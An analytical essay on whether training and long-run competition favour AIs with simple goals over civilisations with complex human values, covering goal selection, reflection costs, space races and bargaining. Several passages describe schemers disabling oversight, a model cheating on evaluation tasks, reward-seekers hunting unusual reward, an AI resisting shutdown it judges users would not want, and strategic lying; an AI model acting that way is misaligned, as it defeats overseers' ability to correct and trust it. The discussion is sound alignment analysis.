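Different goals can lead an AI system to the same scores in training. One model might want to help its users, and another might want only the reward. A third might want paperclips and behave well because it expects this to bring it power later. If all three score equally well, something other than the score must determine which one training produces.

One common argument is that training will tend to produce the goal with the shortest description. Neural networks often learn simple patterns more readily than complicated ones, and a short goal takes less of the network to represent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis partly because reward is a simple goal. Its second reason is that a reward-seeker avoids unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A model that wants paperclips has to work out each time that a good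 score will serve its plans, while a reward-seeker can pursue the score directly.

The first reason looks weak if a goal is only a pointer to a concept the model already has, which by Carlsmith's estimate takes at most 50 bits on average. But the pointer's length could still matter if each extra bit halves the chance that training produces the goal. A goal whose pointer is ten bits longer would then be 1,024 times less likely to emerge, however much spare room the network had. Nobody has shown that real training works like this. Even if it does, differences in reward can outweigh the difference in length. Suppose that in some cases the longer goal always leads to the rewarded answer, while the shorter goal does so half the time. Each such case doubles the odds in favour of the longer goal, so ten of them cancel its ten-bit disadvantage. Description length would therefore matter mostly between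 goals that earn the same reward in training.

The pointer to "fairness" may also well be as short as the pointer to "paperclips". An efficient code gives the shortest labels to the items used most often, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. People write about fairness, honesty and kindness more than about paperclips, so a model trained on their writing might well have shorter pointers to these ideals. A preference for short pointers could then favour familiar human ideals over strange simple objectives. However, the model's concept of fairness might differ from what people would endorse after careful thought, and a preference for short pointers would not correct this, since the pointer to the wrong concept would be at least as short.

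### When different motives produce the same behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model tries to predict an AI's motives from the process that selected them. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to their work, it starts by asking which patterns of thought inside the AI take actions during training that help those same patterns survive into the finished system. Three kinds of pattern can do this well:

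- Fitness-seekers want influence in the finished system for its own sake, or want something closely connected with it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something else in the long run, which could be almost anything, and seek influence as a means to it.
- Kludges are patchworks of drives that happened to earn good scores in training, such as a drive to flatter users and another to write code that passes only the given tests.

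If one way of behaving scores highest in training, the ideal versions of the schemer, the reward-seeker and the kludge all behave that way. All three would cheat when cheating raised their scores, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks doesn't by itself reveal which of them was responsible. Because their scores are equal, training on scores favors none of them. They behave differently when the system is in use and meets new opportunities. A schemer might disable human oversight, and a capable reward-seeker might look for unusual ways to obtain reward. A kludge is less likely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training, because none of its drives would lead it to do so.

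Of the three, a kludge is most like an animal with appetites. It probably takes more parts to describe than a wish for reward, but it needs less computation to act, because a habit of flattery works without any theory of how the grader thinks. Training may therefore favour kludges when computation to reason from one goal is scarcer than room to store many habits. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training doesn't strongly favour short descriptions for their own sake, which is a reason to expect kludges.

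Samuelson and Swinkels' result suggests that this might change as models come to understand their graders better. A model that understands its graders poorly will do better with habits that have worked before, but one that understands them very well can work out what they will reward, including on tasks that none of its habits fit. As models improve, reward-seekers and schemers may catch up with kludges or overtake them on unfamiliar tasks. But developers can add new tasks to training, and each new task can produce another habit instead of a more general goal.

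The follow-up says that the model leaves out important influences on an AI's motives, above all what the AI concludes when it thinks about them. It suggests that this reflection might even be their main cause. The model also leaves out culture. People differ in how much they want status, children or new knowledge, partly because of selection among our ancestors and partly because of what people learned from one another. The follow-up says culture will probably shape AI motives too, once AI systems can remember, communicate and stay coherent for long enough. AI systems whose behaviour was first selected in training could then develop motives that training never rewarded.

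### Whether capable agents settle on one goal

Some people expect a capable agent with conflicting drives to eventually resolve them into one fixed goal. One reason is that a rival can exploit inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent will pay a cent to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for the original apple. The rival can take three cents every round for as long as the agent keeps trading. Another reason is Bostrom's point that agents usually have reason to preserve their present goals, because they are less likely to achieve those goals if they let them change.

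The fruit trader needs to put its preferences in order, but it doesn't need to stop liking any of the fruit. An agent with many values can do the same by deciding how much of one is worth how much of another. If $u_i$ measures how well things are going for value $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight it gets, the agent might maximise

$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

The agent could value one thing ($n = 1$), like the paperclip agent, or a thousand ($n = 1{,}000$), like a civilisation that has agreed on its priorities. Both have a single fixed goal in the sense that matters for consistency, and neither would trade in circles. The pressure to be consistent may therefore reward agents for settling their trade-offs, but it doesn't favour agents with fewer things to trade off. The single learner in Dulberg and colleagues' experiments, for example, had to maximise one quantity that combined four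 needs.

The civilisation has more work to do than the paperclip agent, because its members have 1,000 weights to agree on and the paperclip agent has none. Settling the weights once takes a one-off effort, but the losses compound if members keep reopening the question or lose a little to inconsistency every year. They may also be right to accept some inconsistency. Someone who asks a friend to take the cashews away, then eats them when the friend forgets, seems to have inconsistent preferences. Yet in Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an agent like this can leave more descendants than one whose tastes never depend on which options are in front of it.

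Other researchers doubt that training produces one fixed goal. Bostrom's point explains why an agent would keep such a goal once it had one, but not why an agent with many habits would acquire it. On this view, learned values depend on the situation, and an agent adds to them when it meets a situation they don't cover. For example, someone who grew up to be kind and honest may not be able to decide how to vote on a land tax from those traits alone. They look for a principle that helps them decide, and restrict it or give it up if it conflicts too much with what they already care about.

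Sceptics reply that people do this because of social instincts that an AI needn't have. An AI in an unfamiliar situation might apply its old values badly, without noticing that they no longer fit. It isn't clear whether very capable systems would behave more like people or more like the AI the sceptics describe. If the sceptics are right, an AI with many drives could waste its resources in new situations just as an AI with one badly chosen goal could.

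Agents made up of parts with their own goals face a further difficulty. *Selection processes for subagents*, an essay on when selection produces such agents, considers what would happen if all the parts of a human mind became more intelligent and better at communicating. The parts might reach agreements that covered every situation, but the essay calls it doubtful that the resulting whole would reliably pursue what the person would want on reflection. If they failed to reach such agreements, the mind could use much of its added intelligence on struggles between them. The paperclip agent avoids this problem only if its parts all want paperclips, and because extra drives are useful, it has some reason to build parts that don't.

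Researchers may not be able to tell whether an AI system has one goal or many drives by examining it. They can attribute goals to it whenever this helps them predict its behaviour, or they can look for internal states that correspond to goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither approach measures goal-directedness objectively. One observer might then describe a system as pursuing a single complicated goal and another as having many drives, and both descriptions could fit everything it has done so far. The observers could still disagree about what it would do with a thousand times more resources, when some of its drives might be satisfied and others might not.

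## What reflection and caution cost

The civilisation has more work to do than an agent with one goal. It has to store its values, compare its plans with them and work out the parts it is still unsure about. It also has to protect the people who hold those values, keep rivals from manipulating them, prevent unwanted changes in the values, and turn down gambles that could destroy what it cares about. The paperclip agent avoids some of this work, but less than one might expect. The civilisation's disadvantage depends largely on which of these tasks grow as it grows and which it can postpone.

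### A fixed share or a fixed amount

Suppose the civilisation and the paperclip agent start level, and whatever they invest grows by 5% a year. The civilisation permanently diverts 1% of its resources to reflection, meaning the work of finding out what its values are and what they imply. This lowers its growth rate to 4.95%, so after $t$ years the ratio between the civilisation's resources and its rival's is

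$$e^{-0.01 \times 0.05 \times t}$$

The ratio is about 0.61 after 1,000 years and below 0.01 after 10,000. The civilisation can withstand this loss for centuries, but not indefinitely.

Now suppose the civilisation sets aside 1% of its starting resources for a group of people who reflect on everyone's behalf, and the group stays the same size. The other 99% grow as fast as the rival's resources, so the ratio never falls below 0.99. After a century, the group takes up about 1/15,000 of the civilisation's resources. Even if the group grew by 1% a year, the ratio would settle at about 0.99.

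A group of fixed size may be enough to answer some questions. Deciding how much animal suffering matters doesn't get harder as the number of factories grows, and once the group has an answer, everyone can use it. But new technologies raise new questions, and a civilisation that creates new kinds of minds will have to decide how to treat each kind. If the number of hard questions grows as fast as the economy, or if every citizen has to help answer them, reflection may take a fixed share of resources rather than a shrinking one.

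Storing complex values is the easiest burden to postpone. They probably take up very little of a capable mind's memory, and a civilisation doesn't have to put them in every machine it builds. A mining robot, for example, only needs instructions to guard what it digs up and wait for orders.

Checking plans against values is harder to postpone, because every decision could need it. *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) offers a way to work out how much checking is worthwhile. In its example, an agent has a rule of thumb that takes no effort to use, and it can put effort into deliberation, which tends to move its choice closer to the best one. It should stop when the effort of more thought would outweigh the improvement it expects.

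Suppose the rule of thumb gives a result \$100 worse than the best one, and each hour of thought costs \$10 and halves the remaining loss. Three hours of thought bring the total cost down to \$42.50, slightly less than the total for two hours or four. If the rule of thumb loses only \$10, the first hour costs \$10 and saves \$5, so the agent should follow the rule. The civilisation can therefore consult its values at length before it founds a city and hardly at all when it buys bolts. Small losses over millions of decisions can still add up to a large one, so it would have to review its rules from time to time.

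Deciding how long to think also takes thought, as does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Conlisk argues that this regress seems to rule out optimisation as the basis of all behaviour, so at some point an agent has to rely on something else, such as habit or learning. The paperclip agent has the same problem whenever it decides how carefully to plan a mine.

### Costly optimisers and cheap imitators

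Thinking can survive competition despite costing something every year if it produces something that others cannot get by copying. Conlisk published a model of this in 1980, which *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) describes. Optimisers pay a fixed cost to adapt directly to changing conditions, while imitators pay nothing and follow a social convention that lags behind. Each type's share of the population depends on how well it did in the previous period.

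A simple version shows when the optimisers survive. Let the best action move up or down by a random step each period, with variance $\sigma^2$, and let an agent lose the square of its distance from the best action. Optimisers always find the best action but pay $C$. Imitators copy the population's average action from the period before. If a fraction $p$ of the population are optimisers, an imitator's error is the latest step plus a fraction $1-p$ of its previous error, so its average loss is

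$$\frac{\sigma^2}{p(2-p)}$$

When nearly everyone optimises, an imitator is only one step behind and loses about $\sigma^2$. When 10% optimise, imitators mostly copy one another's outdated behaviour and lose more than five times as much. The two types do equally well when this loss equals $C$, the cost of optimising. This happens when optimisers make up about 13% of the population if $C$ is $4\sigma^2$, and 0.5% if $C$ is $100\sigma^2$. Optimisers never disappear, because imitators lose more as optimisers become rarer.

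The civilisation's engineers could survive this competition, because a rival that only copied their work would always be slightly out of date. Its moral philosophers don't have that protection. A better understanding of fairness doesn't help anyone find metal, so a paperclip agent can ignore their work without becoming less competitive.

The model gives more reason for optimism about how the civilisation could divide the work among its members. A few people can reflect and produce conventions for the rest to follow. But if too few reflect, the conventions may become outdated, and the civilisation may pursue goals its members would no longer endorse.

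Imitation can also earn more than calculation whenever the two meet and still fail to take over. Ding and colleagues study firms that either copy the most profitable output from the previous round or calculate the best response to their competitors' last outputs. Suppose two firms each earn a profit per unit of 12 minus their total output. If both imitate, they can end up producing 6 units each and earning nothing. If one switches to calculating, it cuts its output to 3 and earns 9, while the imitator earns 18.

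The imitator is ahead, but imitation has earned nothing for many rounds, so its average profit is still lower. A firm that compares these averages may switch to calculating. Once both firms calculate, they settle at 4 units each and earn 16. Ding and colleagues find that an industry can end up with only imitators or only calculators in the long run, so the method with the higher profits in a mixed industry need not drive out the other. Neither method costs anything in their model, so it doesn't show how large a thinking cost a firm could bear.

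### Which choices can wait

If Christiano is right that the civilisation can gather flexible influence first and choose its goals later, it can postpone most of its reflection until competition is less intense. He suggested that people might replace one such interim arrangement within about 1,000 years, before they had access to most of the universe's resources.

Wei Dai objects that an AI serving people also has to follow their mistakes. This matters most when the mistakes recur. If people make one bad investment, they lose a fixed share of their wealth. If they overrule their AI's good investments every year, their wealth keeps growing more slowly than their competitors', just as it would if they permanently spent part of it on reflection.

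Christiano replied that he meant the AI should serve the preferences people would have on reflection, not whatever they happened to say. It could use everything a hostile AI might know about which resources are useful. For example, people want to remain in control of their AI even if they can't tell whether they are. An AI that understood this would keep them in control, and it wouldn't pass up a valuable resource because its users didn't recognise the resource's value.

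Dai saw a danger in this answer too. If people tried to switch the AI off, it might resist because it had concluded, perhaps wrongly, that on reflection they would want it to keep running. Christiano thought an AI that understood people well enough would usually judge this correctly, but he also saw reason to make it accept correction even when it believed that people would prefer otherwise on reflection. That would make the AI safer, but it would again have to follow some of its users' mistakes. The size of this disadvantage depends on how often people would overrule the AI and how often they would be wrong when they did.

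Dai also doubted that every important choice can wait. An agent may have to make some choices early in its thinking, regardless of how much calendar time it has. In bargaining, an agent that learns too much about the other side's commitments may find that its best option is to give in, when it might have done better by committing before it learned about them. If a civilisation postponed this choice while its AI grew more capable, the AI might learn too much before the choice was made.

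A commenter replied that most of the thinking needed for competition would do no harm here, since designing better computer cooling, for example, teaches an agent almost nothing about how other civilisations bargain. If necessary, people could forbid the competing AI to bargain with distant civilisations and later give that job to a new AI that lacked the first one's knowledge. This might work if people could separate the two kinds of knowledge, but an AI that had spent centuries dealing with rivals would probably have learned a lot about bargaining.

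The civilisation may also be unable to postpone more ordinary choices. If it lets private companies claim planets while it decides how to divide them fairly, the companies will have a strong interest in the outcome by the time it decides. It could hold the planets in trust instead, but choosing the trustees is also a decision about who should have power. Deferral works best for resources the civilisation can store without deciding who benefits from them.

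### What a year of waiting costs

With no rival, the civilisation could afford to wait a very long time. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything that leaves today to reach, even at the speed of light. The limit is about 16.5 billion light years away, measured by where the galaxies are now. Each year of delay brings it about one light year closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the proportion of the reachable volume lost each year is

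$$\frac{3}{16.5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

Waiting one year reduces what a fleet can reach by about one part in 5.5 billion. Waiting 1,000 years reduces it by one part in 5.5 million, and waiting a million years by about 0.02%. A slower fleet can reach less but loses the same proportion by waiting, provided it keeps up its speed relative to the galaxies it passes. Stars also burn fuel in the meantime, but the Sun uses only about one part in 70 billion of its hydrogen each year.

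These losses are far smaller than the 5% that a growing economy appears to lose by pausing growth for a year. They are smaller because the economy can't keep growing at 5% once it runs short of new resources. If the civilisation eventually reaches the same galaxies, arriving a little later hardly changes what it can do with them.

This changes if the civilisation has a rival. Suppose the civilisation spends a year reflecting before it leaves its solar system, and the paperclip agent leaves the same system at the start of that year. If the agent travels just as fast and can hold whatever it reaches, it will arrive everywhere first. The civilisation will lose almost the whole reachable universe and keep, at most, its own solar system.

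The loss is smaller if the two start from different stars. Let $D$ be the distance between them, $v$ their speed and $T$ the civilisation's delay. Far from both stars, the fraction of space that the civilisation reaches first is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{vT}{D}\right)$$

If the civilisation and its rival start ten light years apart and travel at nearly the speed of light, the civilisation gets half of the territory when it leaves on time. It gets about 45% if it leaves one year late and about 25% if it leaves five years late. If it waits ten years, the rival arrives before it has left and surrounds it. By waiting the first year, the civilisation loses a tenth of the territory it would have had, which is about 500 million times the proportion it would lose without a rival.

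A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the possibility of a race to launch space probes, which could put people who want to reflect at a particular disadvantage. They can reduce the disadvantage by sending probes to claim territory and hold it until they finish reflecting. This doesn't help if they want to reflect on whether they should claim the territory at all. They might worry, for instance, that other beings live there or will evolve there later. The rivals could instead agree to wait together, which would bring the loss from waiting back down to one part in 5.5 billion a year. But each would need to be confident that the others weren't secretly preparing to leave.

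The formula also assumes that an agent can defend what it claims. If late arrivals can easily take territory from early ones, being first matters less, and the civilisation has to devote more resources to defence for as long as the threat lasts.

### Keeping people alive

The civilisation doesn't need people to do its work. In his talk, Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and those values are about the children. Carlsmith expects machines to eventually outcompete human workers at nearly every job. Human values could still compete if AI systems do the work, but the civilisation has to protect its people because it cares about them and needs them to work out what it wants.

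How far supporting everyone sets a civilisation back depends on how well people expect to live. Suppose it takes half of the civilisation's starting resources, and the rest grow at 5% a year. If neither the population nor its standard of living rises, the civilisation's resources settle at half of its rival's, which is a large but one-off loss. After a century, supporting everyone takes less than 1% of its resources. But if people expect to consume a constant share of a growing economy, the civilisation keeps falling further behind. It can therefore keep its people alive and still compete in the long run, but it may not be able to let them share fully in economic growth.

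Humans are also vulnerable because they have biological bodies. Christiano notes that an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. The civilisation can't make the same threat in return, because the AI has no biological body. But the AI depends on power stations, chip factories and other infrastructure, which may be harder or easier to protect than people, and Christiano is unsure which side would have the advantage.

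If it had the technology, the civilisation could freeze some people and revive them after the danger had passed. Christiano thinks this would work in principle, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world where they needed it, and he doesn't expect them to need it. Building several well-separated shelters would be less drastic. If each of five shelters independently had a 10% chance of being lost in an attack, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000. That chance would be much higher if a disease could spread between the shelters or a traitor knew every location.

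### Keeping people's wishes their own

A rival that can't kill the people an AI serves may still be able to change what they want. If an AI is supposed to do "whatever Paul wants", as Christiano puts it, an attacker only has to persuade Paul. The paperclip agent avoids this weakness if its goal is a fixed instruction inside the machine, though an attacker might still tamper with the machine.

One defence is to keep people away from anyone who might manipulate them. Christiano expects people to find this harder to accept than physical protection, because they may be willing to live somewhere safe but not to stop talking to one another. Isolating the whole population would impose a burden every year and take away much of what its members value. Isolating only a small group to do the reflecting would be less of a burden, but everyone else would have to trust the group, and its members might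 lose touch with what other people want.

The civilisation could also record what people want today and tell its AI to ignore any later changes. That would protect the AI's instructions from manipulation, but it would also prevent the civilisation from learning, and it kept people alive as a guide because they hadn't finished working out what they wanted. To allow good arguments but block manipulation, it needs a way to tell them apart, and people will sometimes disagree about which is which. A rival could exploit this by disguising manipulation as argument, so the civilisation may have to keep spending resources on defence for as long as both reflection and competition continue.

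### Telling growth from drift

Values can also change when nobody attacks them. Christiano calls drift between generations the most obvious way people have lost influence in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with precise wishes for the distant future could do little to make later generations carry them out, but one who trusted later generations to be wiser only had to help prevent anything rash in the meantime.

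Christiano is fairly relaxed about this kind of drift, partly because he sees his own values as the product of many such changes. He also thinks machines may make most decisions within about 60 years, which would let people choose whether to hand control to a generation with different values. He is more worried about changes unlike those of the past, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want.

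Machines need very few resources to protect a written description of values from accidental changes. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of each bit, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks. If the machine corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two, the chance of ending up with the wrong bit is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it falls to about one in 100 quadrillion.

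This protects the goal's wording but not its meaning. When a machine learns new concepts or builds a more capable successor, somebody has to check that it or its successor still understands the description the same way. The paperclip agent needs these checks too, because a successor that counted microscopic bits of bent wire as paperclips might satisfy the instruction in a way the original agent would have rejected. Bostrom's argument that agents usually have reason to preserve their goals applies to simple goals as much as to complex ones.

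The civilisation still has the harder job because it wants some changes in its values and not others, whereas the paperclip agent can treat any change in its goal as an error. The civilisation has to decide, for example, whether its grandchildren's greater concern for insects is moral progress or a mistake, and comparing copies can't settle that. It faces such decisions again with each generation, though it can slow their pace by replacing its machines less often or by giving most of them only narrow tasks.

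An agent that doesn't care what its successors want saves whatever others spend on preventing drift, as Carlsmith notes. If preventing drift takes 1% of a careful agent's resources for ever, the indifferent agent's lineage will gain share at the same rate as a civilisation that never reflects. But the lineage may later want something quite different. A paperclip agent that stopped protecting its goal to save resources could leave successors that control a great deal but make no paperclips.

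### Refusing gambles

Caution means giving up growth when dangerous methods are also profitable. Suppose a new technology raises growth by one percentage point a year but gives each user an independent 0.5% chance a year of destroying itself. After 100 years, about 61% of its users survive, and each is about 2.7 times as rich as it would have been without the technology. Together, the survivors own about 1.65 times as much as an equally large group that started with the same wealth and refused the technology. If the annual risk were 2%, only about 14% would survive, and they would own about 0.37 times as much as the cautious group. When the danger affects only the users, they gain share as a group if the extra growth rate exceeds the annual risk.

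Refusing the technology doesn't protect the civilisation if another agent's accident would destroy everyone. With the 0.5% risk, there is a 61% chance that the world survives the century. If it does, a reckless rival that started with equal resources ends up with about 2.7 times as much as the civilisation. To avoid both being destroyed and falling behind, the civilisation has to stop other agents from using the technology or make it safer for everyone.

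Christiano accepts that people who don't care whether the world is destroyed can use strategies that more cautious people can't. But he doesn't think this is a major problem overall, because extinction seems much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. Few people are trying to kill everyone, but he doesn't think there are few enough to make accidents the greater danger. He adds that this depends on technology, could change, and may be wrong even today. He also agrees that people who want a lifeless universe have an advantage, since they are trying to bring about the outcome that others fear most.

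A patient agent that values only paperclips has as much reason as any other agent to avoid ruin, though it might gamble if it were losing so badly that it had little left to protect.

Some dangers would require permanent precautions from anyone who wanted a long future. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse in the structure of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If an agent with few resources could trigger one, somebody would have to police every inhabited region to prevent it. More territory would need more policing, so this would take up a lasting share of resources. The paperclip agent would have as much reason to do it as the civilisation would.

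## How predictability affects trust, bargaining and exploitation

The civilisation and the paperclip agent also have to make deals with each other and with third parties, and a deal depends on what each side expects the other to do. Those expectations are easier to form when an agent's goal is easy to identify or its behaviour is easy to predict. A partner may know exactly what the paperclip agent wants and still be unable to predict when it will break a promise.

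### Goals that others can read

Two of the exceptions on Christiano's list concern goals that are easy to explain. Some values are easier to argue for than others, and people can coordinate more easily around simpler goals. The advantage in argument matters only as long as human opinion affects who gets resources. It also does little for the paperclip agent, whose goal is easy to explain but unlikely to win many converts. It helps goals that are both simple and attractive, like the ideologies of Crawford's fanatics. Their advantage can compound, because converts recruit others, but it runs out when nobody is left to convert.

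The coordination advantage applies better to the paperclip agent. Suppose 1,000 factory owners all want as many paperclips as possible. They may disagree about which machine to buy, but they can settle this by testing both. The civilisation's citizens may agree on every fact about a hospital and a concert hall and still disagree about which to build, and they will have the same argument over the next budget.

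Christiano replies that people with good governance can share flexible resources without agreeing on goals. The citizens could build a power station together, because electricity is useful for both hospitals and concerts, and argue later about how to spend the income. They could also avoid the argument by dividing the income equally. The civilisation can therefore act as one competitor without first settling its values, though it still needs courts and auditors to prevent cheating. The factory owners may need them less.

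A well-known goal might even attract help from strangers who never meet its holder. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce suffering, explores a speculative version of this idea. In a big enough universe, many agents may reason much as we do. If we decide to give some weight to other agents' values, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, so our values may benefit in places we can't reach. But those agents can help us only if they can guess what we value. The post suggests that many agents will know of simple, elegant value systems such as utilitarianism, but few will know of parochial ones.

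A goal can have a short description and still be hard for a distant civilisation to guess. The civilisation might think of "as much happiness as possible" by itself, but it would have no reason to pick paperclips out of millions of equally short goals about small objects.

CLR imagines two value systems, Straightforwardism, whose practical priorities most others share, and Complicatedism, which gets little from those priorities. Straightforwardists are tempted to simply support whatever most value systems favour and expect everyone else to do the same, but Complicatedists have no reason to. The scheme only works if everyone follows the same rule, so each side has to pick a rule that would benefit both about equally, after allowing for how common and powerful they are. Done properly, this gives neither side an unfair advantage, so CLR does not conclude that well-known values win. But it concedes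 that doing this properly may be extremely complicated, and warns that shortcuts will predictably favour some value systems over others. In practice, values that are easy to think of probably keep some advantage.

### Merging instead of trading

Agents in contact with each other can agree on an explicit compromise. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, draws an analogy between two AIs that want to cooperate and two companies that want to do the same. The companies can trade, which means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing some opportunities because neither knows everything the other does. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone in the larger company working for its owners. Merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because the AIs could create a third AI to pursue a compromise between their goals.

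If merging saves effort every year, merged agents' resources grow faster than everyone else's. Suppose enforcing deals uses up 10% of what agents would otherwise invest, and merged agents avoid this entirely. If their resources grow by 5% a year and everyone else's by 4.5%, after a century they will have about 1.6 times as much as unmerged agents who started with the same amount.

A paperclip agent and a staple agent could agree to build a successor that maximises

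$$U = w \cdot \text{paperclips} + (1-w) \cdot \text{staples}$$

They would have to bargain over the weight $w$, but each could read the formula and check that its own goal was included. The civilisation can't write out its half of such a formula. It could write something like "whatever these people conclude after careful thought", but the staple agent would then have to trust the people and their thinking. This is probably the clearest case where a short, exact goal makes cooperation easier.

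Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that an AI apparently can't merge with others if it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people switch it off or change how it works. An AI that nobody can switch off would, by merging with the civilisation's corrigible AI, give the civilisation power over their joint successor. If merging is important for competing, the civilisation has to choose between keeping control of its AI and letting it compete.

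In the same post, Dai argues that AIs that can merge will have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots as long as the robots kept the peace with one another through the same laws that protected human property.

All of this assumes that an AI can isolate its goal and show it to others. A neural network may store its goal in a form that nobody can separate from the rest of its workings, and a goal that is short in English may be just as hard to find there as a long one. Those who expect mergers answer that AIs with separable goals will outcompete the rest, provided they are nearly as intelligent as their competitors. Enforcement is also a problem, because a strong AI that compensates a weaker one for giving up its independence may take the compensation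 back once the weaker AI can no longer resist. Building a successor together avoids this only if both AIs can verify what they have built.

The successor may also have to depart from standard decision theory. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, noticed that two AIs that follow this theory may refuse to merge into a third that follows it, yet agree to merge into one that doesn't. Suppose the paperclip and staple agents share a factory that can make only one product. Both might accept a coin toss to decide which. But standard decision theory never ranks a toss above the better of its two outcomes, so a merged AI that followed it would skip the toss if it valued one product even slightly more. The agent that expected to lose would therefore refuse to merge.

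### A manager who wants more than profit

Some agents gain from having a goal that others can see even when nobody is trying to cooperate. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. If $q$ is their combined output, the price is

$$p = 1 - q$$

If both firms maximise profit, each produces 1/3 of a unit, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9. If the first firm instead visibly commits to producing 1/2, the second can't change that and does best by producing 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, but the first firm's profit rises to 1/8 while the second's falls to 1/16.

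The first firm's owner can make this commitment by hiring a manager whose published contract pays for sales as well as profit. The bonus has to depend on the number of units sold, because without costs revenue and profit are the same thing. If the first manager acts as if each unit were worth an extra $b$, and the second as if it were worth an extra $c$, the first firm's output is

$$q_1 = \frac{1 + 2b - c}{3}$$

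The second firm's output follows the same formula with $b$ and $c$ swapped. With a bonus of 1/4 for the first manager and none for the second, the firms produce 1/2 and 1/4. The owner can offset the bonus with a lower salary, so the bonus itself needn't cost the firm anything.

The second owner can do the same, of course. When both choose the bonus that is best given the other's, each bonus is 1/5:

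| Arrangement | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 and 1/9 |
| Only the first manager gets a bonus | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 and 1/16 |
| Both managers get a bonus | 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/25 and 2/25 |
| The firms merge and share the profit | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 and 1/8 |

When both firms have a bonus, each earns 28% less than if neither had one. But an owner who cancels the bonus while the other keeps it earns less still, about 0.071 instead of 0.080. If the firms merged, each owner would earn as much as the first firm did when it alone had a bonus, but customers would be worse off.

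Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, proved that this example is typical. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every way of distorting a player's aims, some amount of distortion raises the player's payoff, provided others can see it. This happens because a small departure from the best action barely lowers the player's payoff, while the other player's reaction can raise it by much more. If the first manager gets a bonus of 0.01, the firm produces 0.34 instead of 1/3. If the second firm didn't react, this would lower the first firm's profit by about 0.00004. But the second firm cuts its output to 0.33, and the first firm's profit rises by about 0.0011.

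Heifetz and colleagues then model two large populations that contain players with every degree of distortion. Each player repeatedly meets a random member of the other population, and the types that earn more spread faster. Under any such process, the populations don't settle on players who simply maximise what they earn. In one version of the two-firm game, the distortion they settle on approaches 1/5 as the two products become perfect substitutes, the same as the bonus the two owners would choose.

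This is a serious problem for Friedman's argument that competition leaves only firms that behave like profit maximisers. It arises when competitors are few enough to watch each other, as with the paperclip agent and the civilisation. Blume and Easley's coin market doesn't have this problem, because its traders take prices as given and don't respond to one another's goals.

The theorem doesn't favour rich human values, though. The distortion might be altruism, spite, overconfidence or a desire for status, and the game determines which helps. If a little altruism helps in a game, a little spite usually hurts. The civilisation also doesn't need to change its thousand values to benefit. Like the owner in the example, who hires a manager, it could hire a negotiator with a simple, visible goal, as long as the other side believed that it wouldn't overrule the negotiator.

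### What changes when goals are hidden

If the manager's contract is secret, the second firm has no reason to cut its output. The first firm then loses a little profit by making too much and gets nothing in return. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models in which maximising one's actual payoff is stable because players cannot see each other's preferences.

Partial visibility may be enough for distortions to survive. In the two-firm game, they survive when players see each other's preferences with some random error, as long as the error has a known limit, and when preferences are hidden in some share of the encounters. With a bonus of 0.01, the gain when the other firm reacts is about 25 times the loss when it doesn't, so occasional secrecy does little to prevent distortions. However, the result for random error comes from this one example, and the researchers could not extend it to games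 in general.

An agent that only wants paperclips can state its goal in a few words, but an agent with other goals could falsely claim the same thing. To gain from a visible goal, an agent has to give evidence that the goal is real, such as code that others can inspect or a long record of behaviour. A civilisation with complex values may provide such evidence quite well, because its courts, newspapers and political disputes reveal a good deal about what it will and won't do, even though nobody can write its values down.

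Being readable can also be a disadvantage. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that defends a castle. The castle is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI will find out which. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but will only raid the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI that everyone knows to be honest will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 50 on average. An AI that everyone knows to be a liar loses only 10, because the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids the fields.

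### Partners whose drives switch off

Some people argue that homeostatic agents, whose drives switch off once their needs are met, make better partners than maximisers, which always want more of something, because their betrayals are easier to predict. A homeostatic agent may betray a partner, but only when one of its drives gives it a reason, for example if it is running out of water and the partner owns the well. A paperclip maximiser might cooperate for decades and then attack because it has calculated that this will eventually produce 0.01% more paperclips. To predict that, the partner would have to understand the maximiser's whole plan for the distant future. Even a person who cared only about the number of sand crabs in North America would be hard to deal with, because others would need to know a lot about crabs to predict when that person's plans would conflict with their own.

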